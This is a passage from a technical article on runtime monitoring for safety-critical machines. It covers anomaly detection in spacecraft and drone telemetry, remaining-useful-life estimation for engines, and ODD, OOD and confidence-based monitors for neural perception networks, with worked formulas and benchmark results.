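The team searched NASA's incident reports for anomalies that showed up in telemetry and labelled 105 of them in 82 channels. The system found 84 of these (80% recall) and raised 12 false alarms, so 87.5% of its alarms were right (its precision). Without pruning, it found 89 but raised 93 false alarms. Recall was 90% for point anomalies and 69% for those that depended on context or sequence. It was also lower for Curiosity (69%) than for SMAP (86%), which Hundman and colleagues attribute to rover activities missing from the short training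 records.

The test overstated the system's precision, as they acknowledge, because it covered only about five days around each known anomaly and left out channels with no anomalies. In a pilot that began in October 2017, the system monitored over 700 SMAP channels and found several confirmed anomalies. But false alarms were a major obstacle to its adoption, because investigating even a couple of them could discourage the engineers.

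An autoencoder needs no forecast. It is a network that squeezes a stretch of telemetry through a narrow middle layer and then rebuilds it. After training on healthy data, it rebuilds familiar patterns well and unfamiliar ones badly, so the monitor uses the reconstruction error,

$$s = \frac{1}{LF}\sum_{i=1}^{L}\sum_{j=1}^{F}(x_{ij}-\hat{x}_{ij})^2,$$

for $L$ time steps and $F$ channels. Jha, von Enzberg and Hillebrand, at the German research institute Fraunhofer IEM, compared three networks of this family on a mobile robot in a factory. An LSTM version did best, with an F1 score of 0.751. F1 is a kind of average of precision and recall, so a detector that caught three faults in four, with one alarm in four false, would score about the same. An autoencoder can fail by being too capable, since a network that has learned to rebuild almost any smooth curve also rebuilds the curve of a failing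 motor.

An isolation forest cuts the data at random, repeatedly, until each reading is separated from the rest. An unusual reading needs few cuts because it has few neighbours. If $h$ is the average number of cuts needed to isolate a reading and $c$ is the number expected for an ordinary one, the anomaly score is $2^{-h/c}$. For samples of 256 readings, $c$ is about 10.2, so an ordinary reading scores 0.5 and one isolated after four cuts scores 0.76. The method is fast and needs no labels, but unless engineers feed it whole windows of readings, it treats each reading separately and misses contextual anomalies.

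One-class methods, such as the one-class support vector machine, draw a boundary around the normal data and flag whatever falls outside it. The boundary goes out of date when normal behaviour changes. *An Efficient One-Class SVM for Anomaly Detection in the Internet of Things* (2021) gives the example of a software upgrade, after which harmless network traffic from connected devices may trigger alarms until somebody retrains the model.

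### Foundation models for telemetry

All of these methods need data from the machine itself, which a new machine doesn't have. Time-series foundation models might avoid this problem. They are large networks trained on many kinds of time series so that they can forecast series that weren't in their training data.

In *Exploring Zero-Shot Foundation Models for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection*, Uray, Messineo and colleagues (2026) tested Google's TimesFM, a time series foundation model, on 51 channels from a water treatment plant without further training. Using its forecast errors to detect anomalies gave an F1 score close to zero. The error jumped when an anomaly began and ended but was close to zero in between, because the model forecasts from the last 100 readings. Once those readings all came from the faulty period, it forecast the fault accurately. Feeding the model's internal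 representations into an isolation forest raised F1 to 0.480. Principal component analysis, a decades-old method that learns how the channels normally vary together and measures deviations from that pattern, scored 0.833.

That result comes from one model on one data set, and other results are better. *RATFM* (2025) gives foundation models a similar past series along with the one to forecast, and reports better detection than the same models achieve without it. Even without it, they outperformed the other existing methods in its tests. *Towards Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Time Series Anomaly Detection* (2025) trains a model for anomaly detection from the start. The model came first in 38 of 64 comparisons with other foundation models, though a simple moving variance was still competitive on several of the data sets. *Normality Constraint Learning* (2026) adds a plug-in to ten foundation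 models to improve their detection, and compares the results with both one-line formulas and deep networks.

Uray and colleagues suggest using such models to detect the moment of change. This would suit a fault that starts abruptly, provided the monitor keeps the alarm on after the error fades. For a lasting fault, the evidence so far favours a model that is fitted to the healthy machine and not updated afterwards.

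### The European Space Agency's telemetry benchmark

Kotowski and colleagues, working with the European Space Agency's (ESA's) operations engineers, ran a much larger test of these methods on data from real satellites. They published annotated telemetry from three missions and used two for their benchmark. Together, these two have 176 channels, 17.5 years of data and about 1.55 billion data points. The annotations mark 148 anomalies and 690 "rare nominal events", which are unusual but harmless changes such as commanded manoeuvres, calibrations and resets. The same reset can be nominal if operators commanded it and an anomaly if they didn't. None of the benchmarked algorithms could explicitly distinguish rare nominal events from anomalies, so the main results count detecting either as correct.

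On six channels of the first mission, an adapted version of the NASA forecasting system reached a precision of 0.999 and a recall of 0.424. On all of that mission's channels, its precision fell to 0.050, since every extra channel adds another chance of a false alarm. On all channels of the second mission, a rule that flags readings more than five standard deviations from the average scored best, with a recall of 0.972 and a precision of 0.203. This rule is little more than a limit check. No algorithm accurately identified the nine real anomalies among that mission's many harmless events.

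Results from 2026 are better, as the table shows for all channels of the first mission.

| Method | Source | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation forest | Kotowski and colleagues | below 0.001 | 0.967 |
| Adapted NASA forecasting networks, with pruning | Kotowski and colleagues | 0.050 | 0.870 |
| LSTM autoencoder, retrained monthly | Alcarria and colleagues | 0.852 | 0.408 |
| Graph attention network, trained on labelled anomalies | Nguyen and colleagues | 0.832 | 0.627 |

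Alcarria, Sánchez and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Unsupervised Anomaly Detection for Spacecraft Telemetry with Adaptive EVT Thresholding*, trained an autoencoder on each month of one mission's data and tested it on the next, so their system could start work in the mission's second month. They used no labels. However, they chose the autoencoder for this mission, and a clustering method for a second mission, after statistically analysing both complete records, which an operator would not have so early. On the second mission, the system flagged about a fifth of the normal data points (a true negative rate of 0.801).

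Nguyen, Rozenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Deployable Satellite Anomaly Detection*, used up to seven years of labelled telemetry to train a network that learns which channels affect one another. They report an accuracy of 0.977 and say they scored whole events, but under their own formula the network's precision and recall give about 0.56. They may have scored individual time points for this network, which would make the comparison with the table's other rows unreliable. The studies also split the data differently.

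A system trained on labeled anomalies can learn them too closely. *A Hierarchical Ensemble Pipeline for Anomaly Detection in ESA Satellite Telemetry* (2026) describes a competition entry that used patterns mined from known anomalies. The entry ranked first on the public leaderboard with a score of 0.931, but third on the private one with 0.853.

For ESA, a recall of 0.4 with few false alarms may usefully add to what engineers already do by hand. It would be far too low for the self-driving car in the earlier example, whose monitor had to catch 99.5% of dangerous failures. Recall on these data isn't the same as coverage, since many of the annotated events are harmless, but the gap between 40% and 99.5% is very large.

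### Slow wear and the moving baseline

Retraining keeps a monitor up to date with a machine's normal changes, but it can also make the monitor treat a fault as normal. Suppose a failing bearing raises a motor's current by 0.1% of its original value on each flight, and the monitor compares each flight with a running average that gives the newest flight a weight of one tenth. The average lags behind the current by about ten flights, so the difference between them settles at 1%. With an alarm limit of 5%, the monitor has still not raised an alarm after 300 flights, when the motor draws 30% more current than when it was new. If the monitor had compared each flight with a fixed record from the new motor, it would have raised an alarm after about 50 flights.

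Abrupt faults can disappear in the same way. *When Does Spatial Cooperation Help?* (2026) describes a radio-monitoring experiment in which a detector kept updating its estimate of the background while an unauthorised transmitter was on. After about 150 samples, its anomaly score had dropped below the alarm limit, although the transmitter was still on. A detector that stopped updating during an alarm kept the alarm on, but its background estimate became outdated. A version that also estimated how fast the background was drifting recovered better. But when the experimenters raised the signal gradually, every version came to treat it as background.

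*Real-time and adaptive anomaly detection algorithm for cyclostationary models* (2026) recommends that a system suspend its anomaly decisions when the operating regime changes, retrain on data from the new regime and then resume. This reduces false alarms after changes such as a new payload. However, the machine lacks this monitor during retraining, and someone has to confirm that the new regime is healthy before the system learns it.

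Even with a fixed model, slow wear may produce residuals too small to stand out one at a time. A cumulative sum (CUSUM) test adds them up:

$$C_t = \max(0,\; C_{t-1} + r_t - \kappa),$$

where $r_t$ is the residual in standard deviations and $\kappa$ is an allowance that stops ordinary noise from accumulating. If wear shifts the residual by 0.5 and $\kappa$ is 0.25, the sum reaches an alarm level of 10 after about 40 readings. A limit of three standard deviations on single readings would take about 160 on average, with more false alarms. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for robot controllers, simulates wear such as joint stiffening as a gradual change over 200 steps, and notes that such a change suits CUSUM, while detectors of instant outliers register nothing at first.

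A monitor may also be too slow for the machine it protects. Hong (2026), in *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, added a growing drift to the velocity readings of four simulated robots and monitored the prediction errors of a network that forecast each robot's next readings. The detectors almost never fired below a certain rate of drift and almost always fired slightly above it. The exception was a one-legged hopping robot, which at one drift rate fell after 25 time steps on average, while the detector needed about 50 time steps of data. This robot was fragile anyway and fell in about half of the runs with almost no drift.

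Hong also found that no detector caught an error that rose and fell in a regular cycle, and attributes this to the positive and negative parts cancelling out. The cyclic error's small size may also be part of the reason. At the same nominal intensity, the steadily growing error ended up 700 times as large as the cyclic error's peak.

### Drone faults in real flight

Most tests of fault detection for aircraft use simulated faults, because real ones can destroy the aircraft. For *ALFA*, Keipour, Mousaei and Scherer (2019) deliberately caused faults in a model aeroplane with a two-metre wingspan while it flew itself, and published the data. A command from the ground cut the engine or locked a control surface in place, and a safety pilot could take over at any time, which restored the controls. *UAV-SEAD* (2026) calls ALFA the most commonly used data set of drone anomalies.

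The dataset is small, with 47 processed flights. Of these, 23 have an engine failure, 14 have a stuck rudder, elevator or aileron, and ten have no fault. The paper's abstract gives 24 control-surface scenarios, and *UAV-SEAD* repeats the figure, but the detailed table shows that it includes the ten flights with no fault. Only one flight has a rudder stuck to the left and only one has both ailerons stuck, so a good overall score mostly reflects how well a method detects engine failures.

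The data contain about 66 minutes of normal flight and 13 minutes of flight after a fault. An hour of normal flight is enough to reveal a monitor that constantly raises false alarms, but not to test a requirement like the previous section's limit of one false alarm in 1,000 hours. After an engine failure, the recordings last about 16 seconds on average. Keipour and colleagues point out that the data include no sensor faults or gradual errors, and they left out faults that the safety pilot might not have been able to recover from.

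Studies using ALFA also make choices that affect what their scores mean. *TGTV* (2026) cuts the flights into four-second windows that start half a second apart. After a fault begins, it takes four seconds for a window to contain only faulty flight, and in that time a drone that has lost all lift can fall more than 70 metres. The detector may well react to a partly faulty window, but a score averaged over windows doesn't show how soon it reacts. Keipour and colleagues recommend reporting the longest detection time as well as the average.

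### Combining physics and learning in underwater gliders

In practice, engineers often combine the approaches. The University of York's *Identifying sensing deviations* gives guidance based on underwater gliders, uncrewed vehicles that travel long distances by changing their buoyancy. A glider has few sensors, so the guidance recommends using physics to create virtual ones. For example, software can calculate the buoyancy force from the vehicle's volume and the water's density, pressure and temperature. A learned model then receives the calculated force along with the real readings.

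Engineers first list every sensor and mark the redundant ones. The guidance also recommends a failure mode and effects analysis, a systematic list of how each part can fail and what would follow. The engineers then clean the signals and align them to common time stamps. They assemble healthy data for training and for choosing the network's settings, and keep a test set with as many of the listed failures as they can find. The gliders' developers used about 100,000 samples for training, another 100,000 for validation and 43,000 for testing, with seven kinds of anomaly.

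The learned model is a bidirectional generative adversarial network (BiGAN) with three parts. The first compresses telemetry into a code, the second generates telemetry from a code, and the third learns to distinguish real pairs of telemetry and code from generated ones. The anomaly score combines the reconstruction error with a measure taken from the third part. When one glider lost a wing, the output included the deviation in each signal as well as the overall score, which helps an operator start diagnosing the fault.

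Gliders report by satellite and may send only a fraction of their readings, so the procedure includes a test on thinned-out data. The thinning had little effect on the method's results. The method's main limitation is that it needs a lot of data from healthy operation, which a new vehicle can't supply. The guidance for new vehicles is to use simulated data first and then adapt the model to the real vehicle. The sample counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because successive readings from one dive are nearly the same and the data include only seven kinds of anomaly.

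### How long a worn part will last

The remaining useful life of a part is the time, or the number of flights, until it no longer meets a stated standard. To estimate it, engineers need a measure of wear, a limit and a rate of growth. If wear $D$, as a fraction of the limit, grows exponentially at a rate $\lambda$ per flight, the remaining life is

$$\mathrm{RUL} = \frac{\ln(1/D)}{\lambda}.$$

A bearing at 20% of its limit with $\lambda = 0.02$ has about 80 flights left. If the engineers know only that $\lambda$ lies between 0.015 and 0.03, it has between 54 and 107 flights left. At 80% of the limit, the same uncertainty gives 7 to 15 flights. The estimate becomes more precise as failure approaches, but there is less time to use it. An operator who can replace the bearing only every ten flights should plan for 7 flights, even though the central estimate is 11.

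The growth rate is only one source of uncertainty. Sensors measure wear imperfectly, the model of wear may be wrong, and future use affects how fast parts wear out. For example, a drone that starts to carry heavier parcels will wear out its motors sooner. A prediction should therefore include a range or a probability distribution. *Uncertainty-Aware Deep Learning Framework for Remaining Useful Life Prediction in Turbofan Engines* (2025) finds that studies of jet engines mostly give a single number and rarely report the error for the last 30 flights, when it matters most for safety. The paper puts that error at more than 8 to 12 flights for existing methods.

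Learned models estimate a part's remaining life directly from sensor readings, but training them requires records of parts that ran until they failed. Such records are rare because operators replace safety-critical parts before they fail. Researchers have therefore relied on C-MAPSS, a set of simulated turbofan engine records from NASA. *Damage Propagation Modeling for Aircraft Engine Run-to-Failure Simulation* describes how its developers imposed exponential losses of flow and efficiency on parts of a simulated engine, with random starting points and random rates up to a maximum. A network that does well on these data has learned to recognise the wear pattern the developers chose, which real engines may not follow.

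The data come in four subsets with between 100 and 260 training engines each, according to *Deep Domain Adaptation for Turbofan Engine Remaining Useful Life Prediction* (2025). Two subsets cover a single operating condition and two cover six. Each flight is recorded as one snapshot of 21 sensors, seven of which researchers commonly drop because their readings never change. With only one snapshot per flight, the data don't show how an engine behaves during a climb. They are also little use for testing diagnosis because they have no failure-mode labels. *General Value Functions for Remaining Useful Life and Failure-Mode Prediction* (2026) had to create its own by clustering the sensor records.

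Scores on C-MAPSS are also hard to compare because not every study caps the true remaining life of an engine. *Uncertainty Quantification as a Complementary Latent Health Indicator for Remaining Useful Life* (2025) notes that many studies cap it at 125 flights, on the grounds that a fairly new engine shows no wear to measure. If an engine has 200 flights left, a prediction of 125 then scores as perfect although it is 75 flights too low. The cap is reasonable for a maintenance planner who only cares about the last hundred flights, but it lowers the average error.

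A newer data set, N-CMAPSS, removes some of these limits. According to *CruiseBench* (2026), N-CMAPSS takes flight profiles from real recordings, simulates climb, cruise and descent, and makes the wear depend on how the engine has flown. *Fault Prognosis of Turbofan Engines* (2023) counts 90 engines and 6,825 flights, with most engines lasting between 60 and 100 flights. The wear is still simulated, and there are far fewer engines than in C-MAPSS. One subset has only three test engines, so a single engine that wears unusually can change a method's score considerably.

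## Watching a learned perception component

Unlike an engine monitor, a monitor for a perception network usually has no measurement to check the network's output against, so it has to rely on indirect signs of trouble. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier et al., 2026) sorts monitors into three kinds by where they look for those signs.

An ODD monitor checks whether the machine is working in the conditions its designers specified, such as a range of altitudes. An OOD monitor compares the input with the training data. An OMS monitor checks the network's output, or its activations (the numbers its internal layers compute), for signs that this particular answer is wrong.

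### What each kind of monitor catches

Suppose a drone uses a neural network to look for people on a landing pad. Its designers trained the network on images taken from 20 to 50 metres up, but the drone is now at 80 metres. A person covers only about 39% as many pixels as at 50 metres, so the network may report an empty pad. An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor that measures brightness may find nothing unusual, because the grass and the light look much as they did in training. Many out-of-model-scope (OMS) monitors test the activations behind each object the network detects, so they have nothing to test when it detects none. An operational design domain (ODD) monitor can raise the alarm using only the altimeter.

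An OOD monitor is more useful when an aircraft is on the correct approach path but its camera produces grainy images. An ODD monitor that checks only the aircraft's position and angle raises no alarm, because both are within limits. The grain gives the picture far more edges than the training images had, which an OOD monitor can measure. When Dario and colleagues tested monitors on a network that finds runways in camera images, the OMS monitor missed most of the errors that such noise caused.

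If the network marks a taxiway as the runway on a clear day, when the aircraft is on its path and the image is sharp, only the OMS monitor has a chance of catching the error. It might do so because the network's activations may differ from those it produces when it detects the runway correctly.

Researchers often call a method an OOD detector even if it reads the network's activations, but Dario and colleagues class any method that reads activations as an OMS monitor. They do so because an odd activation can come from a strange image or from a misreading of an ordinary one, and the monitor cannot distinguish the two. They also reserve "OOD" for inputs inside the ODD, so that the monitors' jobs don't overlap.

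### Rules for position, time and weather

An ODD monitor is usually a list of limits. It raises an alarm unless every measured quantity $v_j$ satisfies

$$a_j \le v_j \le b_j.$$

Torens, Jünger and colleagues (2025), in *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components*, wrote such limits for a drone that stood in for an air taxi. Its network had to detect people on the landing site, whom the team simulated with puppets. The drone could fly at up to 100 metres and 15 m/s, but the limits for the network were 20 to 50 metres, at most 10 m/s, and a camera angle within 10° of its normal position. Greater height makes people smaller in the image, and higher speed can blur it. A geofence kept the drone over the airfield, where the background was uniform.

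The team chose these values using the available training data and engineering judgement. Fixed limits are simple, but the European aviation regulator's definition of an ODD also lets the range of one quantity depend on another. For example, the speed limit could depend on height. The ground crosses the image at a rate proportional to speed divided by height, so flying at 4 m/s at 20 metres causes as much motion blur as 10 m/s at 50 metres. A drone flying at 10 m/s at 20 metres would be within the fixed limits but have two and a half times that blur.

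Some operating limits come from testing where a network fails. *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, by He and Schumann, uses a flight simulator to study a network that steers an aircraft along the centre of a runway. The network's designers had trained it only on images from 9 in the morning. In the afternoon the aircraft cast a shadow on the runway, and the system effectively stopped working. He and Schumann added a rule that allows operation only between 9:00 and 14:30, although they report that performance dropped after 14:00. The time of day also doesn't reliably predict the shadow, which moves with the season and disappears under cloud.

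Other rules in the monitor concern the camera. One depends on where dirt is on the lens, because dirt did little harm in most places but prevented successful operation in a few. The monitor also allows short, infrequent violations to avoid raising too many false alarms.

Rules take little computation, and He and Schumann describe their monitor's needs as minimal compared with the network's. Engineers can also verify rules in ways that they can't verify a neural network. But a rule covers only conditions that someone thought of and a sensor can measure. Dario and colleagues specified clear daylight without fog or rain for their runway detector, but their images came with no weather data, so their ODD monitor checked only the aircraft's position and attitude.

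Training data may not match the ODD either. The team checked 12,212 training images against the permitted approach path and found that only 7,868 (64%) fell inside it. They removed the rest before training. An OOD monitor fitted to the full set would have accepted images from outside the ODD as familiar.

### Simple statistics of the image

Nobody can list every acceptable image, but software can reduce an image to a few numbers and compare those with the training set. Torens and colleagues use brightness, colour saturation, the amount of edges and entropy. Entropy measures how varied the pixels are:

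$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of pixels at brightness level $i$. A blank grey image has an entropy of 0 bits, and an image that uses 256 levels equally has 8. Haze tends to lower the entropy because it squeezes the pixels into fewer levels.

Dario and colleagues compute the same four numbers for every training image and fit a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, to each. The monitor rejects an image if any of its four numbers falls in the extreme tails, for instance the outermost 1%. If the four tests were independent and each rejected 1% of ordinary images, the monitor would reject $1 - 0.99^4 \approx 3.9\%$ of them. At 30 frames a second, that is more than one rejected frame every second on average, so a single rejected frame can't be enough to stop the machine.

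The approach also works for inputs other than images. Hodge and colleagues give the example of software that assumes Celsius when the system assumes Fahrenheit. A mild day of 68°F is then read as 68°C, which is hotter than any weather in the training data.

Image statistics, such as overall brightness, don't identify what a picture shows. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that divides street scenes into known classes, which don't include "dog". When a dog crosses the road, the network can't label it correctly, but the dog hardly changes the brightness of the whole image. The paper's other examples include an overturned lorry, and pedestrians in winter clothes in front of a detector trained in summer. These belong to known classes but look or behave unusually. Detecting them requires software that interprets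 the scene, usually another learned component with gaps of its own.

### Confidence and energy scores

The simplest OMS monitor uses the maximum softmax probability, which is the highest of the class probabilities $p_k$ that the softmax formula gives:

$$s_{\text{soft}} = \max_k p_k.$$

The monitor rejects answers whose probability is too low. In the earlier example of a cable against cloud, raw scores of 6, 1 and 0 gave "open sky" a probability of 99%, so this monitor would accept the wrong answer.

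The energy score keeps some information that the softmax formula discards:

$$s_{\text{energy}} = T \log \sum_j e^{z_j/T}.$$

Here $z_j$ is the raw score for class $j$ and $T$ is a setting called the temperature. A higher energy score indicates a more familiar input, though some papers reverse the sign. Suppose that ordinary pictures of open sky produce scores of about 12, 7 and 6. The differences between these scores are the same as for the cable, so the softmax probability is also 99%. With $T = 1$, however, the energy score is about 12 for ordinary sky and 6 for the cable, so a limit of 9 would separate them. If the cable also produced scores of 12, 7 and 6, neither method could detect it.

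Engineers can adjust the softmax score by dividing the raw scores by a high temperature before applying the softmax formula. This flattens the probabilities, so the result depends mainly on how far the top raw score is above the average. ReAct adjusts either the softmax or the energy score by clipping the highest activations in the last layer before the score is computed. These methods need no retraining and almost no computing. The softmax and energy scores also work on a supplier's sealed network if it outputs its raw scores, but ReAct does not, because it changes values inside the network.

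### Distances and boxes inside the network

A network's later layers turn an image into a list of features, which the last layer uses to choose a class. Engineers can record these features for the training images and measure how far a new image's features $\phi(x)$ lie from them. The Mahalanobis distance compares them with the average $\mu_k$ of each class:

$$s_{\text{M}} = \min_k\, (\phi(x)-\mu_k)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_k),$$

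where $\Sigma$ describes how the features normally vary together. The formula has the same form as the Kalman filter test for a chipped propeller. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 3 and another of 0.5, and that they vary independently. A departure of 3 units adds 1 to the score in the first feature and 36 in the second.

This distance suits features that form one rounded cloud per class. If the features for "runway" form a ring, say, their average lies in the empty middle, and an image that lands there scores as perfectly normal. Nearest-neighbour distance avoids this problem by measuring the distance to the $k$-th closest training example:

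$$s_{\text{NN}} = \lVert \phi(x) - \phi(x_{(k)}) \rVert.$$

It makes no assumption about the shape of the cloud, but the machine has to store the features and search them for every image.

Box abstraction is faster. For each feature $j$, engineers record the lowest value $l_j$ and the highest value $u_j$ among the training examples. The monitor accepts an answer only if $l_j \le \phi_j(x) \le u_j$ for every feature. Since a box also encloses regions with no training examples, Dario and colleagues first group the examples into clusters and give each cluster its own box. The monitor then accepts an answer only if the feature values fall inside at least one box.

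A single outlier can greatly enlarge a box fitted to training examples. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, found that one of their networks misclassified 127 of the 50,000 images it had trained on, and that these were often outliers. Leaving misclassified images out when fitting the boxes raised the monitor's average recall of errors slightly, from 0.75 to 0.77, with precision almost unchanged at 0.68.

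### Ensembles and consistency checks

An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train separately for the same task. If $p_m$ is the set of class probabilities from network $m$ and $\bar p$ is the average over all $M$ networks, a common measure of their disagreement is

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m),$$

where $H$ is the entropy formula given above, applied to class probabilities. If one network gives "clear ground" a probability of 95% and another gives it 5%, the average is 50% and the disagreement is 0.71 bits. If both give 50%, the average is the same but the disagreement is zero, because they share the same doubt. A related method, Monte Carlo dropout, runs one network several times with different units switched off at random. Dario and colleagues put conformal prediction, a way of attaching an error rate to a set of possible answers, in the same family.

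Networks trained on the same images share the gaps in that data. If the training images for an ensemble of five networks contain no cables, all five may confidently classify a cable as open sky, and the ensemble will show no disagreement.

Consistency checks use knowledge of the physical world instead. A car driving at 30 m/s with a camera that records 30 frames a second gets one metre closer to a stopped lorry in each frame. If the perception software places the lorry at 80 metres and then at 60 metres in the next frame, at least one answer is wrong. For objects in an image, the monitor can predict where the outline $A$ from the last frame should now be and compare it with the new outline $B$:

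$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}.$$

This ratio is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Other checks detect outlines of an impossible size and labels that flip between frames. He and Schumann's monitor also raises an alarm if the network's output jumps or stays exactly the same for too long, since a moving aircraft should produce changing values.

A network that misses a cable in every frame passes all these tests. In the Tesla crashes described earlier, the software lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it. A check across frames could catch the loss of a tracked vehicle, but it has nothing to compare if the vehicle never appeared in the output.

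A second sensor can help with steady misses. If a camera estimates distance with a standard deviation of 4 metres and radar with 0.5 metres, their readings should rarely differ by more than $3\sqrt{4^2 + 0.5^2} \approx 12$ metres. The comparison doesn't show which sensor is wrong. It also works only where both sensors can detect the object, and both may miss a thin cable.

### What the monitors need and cost

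The table gives rough estimates, calculated from the formulas, of the computing resources needed for a network with ten classes and a layer of 512 features, fitted to 50,000 training images. Efficient search methods can reduce the resources needed for nearest neighbours.

| Method | What it needs | Work for each image |
|---|---|---|
| Rules | Stated limits and sensors to check them | A few comparisons |
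| Image statistics | The training images | A pass or two over the pixels |
| Softmax and energy scores | The network's raw scores | A few operations per class |
| Mahalanobis distance | Internal features and labelled training data | About 270,000 multiplications |
| Nearest neighbours | Internal features and about 100 MB of storage | About 26 million multiplications |
| Boxes | Internal features and correct training examples | Up to 1,024 comparisons per box |
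| Ensemble of five | Five trained networks | Five times the network's own work |
| Consistency checks | Earlier frames or a second sensor, and expert rules | Little computing, but sometimes a wait for more frames |

ODD and OOD monitors don't need the network's output, so they can reject an image before the network runs. OMS monitors can run only after at least part of the network's computation, which uses some of the available time. Dario and colleagues run the three in sequence and send an image to the next monitor only if it passes the current one.

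### Unfamiliar does not mean wrong

Much research on perception monitors tests only whether they can separate the training distribution from other data. Guérin and colleagues argue that this is the wrong test. If $f(x)$ is the network's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the correct one, the network's scope is

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

and an ideal monitor rejects everything outside it. An ideal OOD detector rejects everything outside the training distribution, which is a different set.

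The set of out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs is also poorly defined. Guérin and colleagues brightened photographs from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes such as cats, ships and lorries. Their network's accuracy fell from 93.7% on the originals to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9% at brightness factors of 2, 3 and 4. These figures give no clear point at which the images become OOD. If engineers count images brightened by a factor of 2 as OOD, an ideal OOD detector will reject about four correct answers for each wrong one among them.

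To measure the gap, the team built 27 test sets from three collections of familiar images. Each set added unfamiliar images of one type: objects from new classes, images with altered brightness, blur or pixelation, or images deliberately altered to cause errors. They ran two networks on each set, for a total of 54 cases. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known labels for familiar and unfamiliar images, and counted how many of the network's errors it caught.

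New classes should be the easiest case for this detector, since the network is always wrong about them. Even there, its median recall of errors was below 0.93, so it missed more than 7% of the errors in at least half of those cases. All the missed errors were on familiar images. Recall was even lower for the other two types, and the detector also rejected many correct answers.

The gap could be much wider in service, where unfamiliar inputs are usually rarer than in a benchmark. A network might be wrong on 6.3% of familiar images and on every image from a new class. With 10,000 images of each, it makes 630 errors on the familiar images and 10,000 on the new ones, so a perfect OOD detector catches 94% of the errors. If only 100 of 10,000 images come from a new class, the network makes about 624 errors on the other 9,900, and the detector catches 100 of 724 errors, or 14%.

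The choice of test also affects which monitor looks best. Guérin and colleagues compared six monitors, including the softmax, energy, Mahalanobis and box methods. The box monitor clearly had the highest recall for the network's errors, but not for unfamiliar images. A developer who chose a monitor using only results on unfamiliar images might reject the one that catches the most errors. The experiments used small images and classification only, so the exact figures may not hold for a detector that has to locate objects in a large scene.

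*Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of alarm thresholds, adopts the same standard: a good monitor rejects wrong answers and accepts right ones. This is hard to achieve because, for a network that answers only yes or no, a perfect OMS monitor would amount to a perfect network. Reversing every answer the monitor rejected would correct all the network's errors. Real OMS monitors can only look for signs that tend to accompany errors.

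Out-of-distribution (OOD) monitors remain useful because a network's correct answers on strange images may be partly luck, and a monitor that uses only the input does not depend on activations that the strange image has already disturbed. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by the errors they catch and also testing them on every type of unusual input that the safety analysis identifies, since a monitor may do well on one type and badly on another. People can also craft inputs that defeat both a network and its monitor.

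### Why a model can rate foreign images as likely

An OOD monitor can fail badly if it relies on a generative model, which learns the probability density $p(x)$ of the training images, and rejects images with a low density. For example, a model trained on CIFAR-10 can give higher densities to photographs of house numbers, which contain none of its ten classes, than to CIFAR-10 images. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018) reports that likelihoods alone could not identify the training set or inputs like it. The models appeared to capture low-level statistics rather than meaning.

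A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose that each of the 3,072 numbers in a small colour image follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the model has learned this exactly. Up to a constant, the log density of an image is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{3072} x_i^2.$$

A training image scores about −1,536 on average. A foreign image with less contrast, whose numbers have a variance of 0.25, scores about −384. The model assigns it a far higher likelihood than any typical training image, although it would almost never generate such an image. A completely blank image scores 0, the highest possible score.

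In this example, rejecting inputs with unusually high or unusually low density would solve the problem. Real images are more complicated, and researchers disagree about why detection fails on them. In a 2021 paper, Zhang and others consider it implausible that the relevant unfamiliar images lie where the true density is high, and argue that very small errors in the estimated density are enough to make detection fail. Generative models have detected unfamiliar images when researchers used other measures or changed the training.

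### When OOD detection cannot be learned

Any detector that learns only from familiar data has to cope with unfamiliar data it has never seen. In 2022, Fang, Li and colleagues, in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, asked when an algorithm can do this reliably. In their framework, a situation $D$ consists of a familiar distribution, an unfamiliar one and the share $\alpha$ of unfamiliar inputs in service. The algorithm $A$ receives a sample $S$ of $n$ familiar examples and chooses a rule from a set $\mathcal{H}$. OOD detection is learnable for a collection of situations if, for every $D$ in it,

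$$\mathbb{E}_S\!\left[R_D(A(S)) - \inf_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R_D(h)\right] \le \epsilon(n), \qquad \epsilon(n) \to 0.$$

$R_D(h)$ is the average loss of rule $h$, counting both wrong labels on familiar inputs and failures to detect unfamiliar ones. With enough data, the algorithm must come close to the best rule in $\mathcal{H}$, and the same bound $\epsilon(n)$ must hold for every situation in the collection.

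Fang and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do this if the collection contains every possible situation, unless the rules in $\mathcal{H}$ are trivial. The main obstacle is overlap, where some inputs could come from either distribution. Suppose that a fifth of familiar images and half of unfamiliar ones are pale and featureless. Accepting pale images causes errors on $0.5\alpha$ of all inputs, and rejecting them causes errors on $0.2(1-\alpha)$. Accepting them is therefore better only if $\alpha$, the share of inputs that are unfamiliar, is below about 29%. The training data contain no unfamiliar inputs, so they give no information about $\alpha$.

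A further theorem shows that detection can remain unlearnable even when the two distributions never produce the same input. It makes three assumptions about the rules. For any input, some rule in $\mathcal{H}$ must reject it. There must be no upper limit on how many inputs a rule can accept. $\mathcal{H}$ must also have a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that its rules can divide into accepted and rejected in every possible way. Neural networks of a fixed size generally have a finite VC dimension, which is normally enough to make ordinary classification learnable. It is not enough for detection, because a finite sample leaves gaps between the examples and unfamiliar inputs could lie in any of them.

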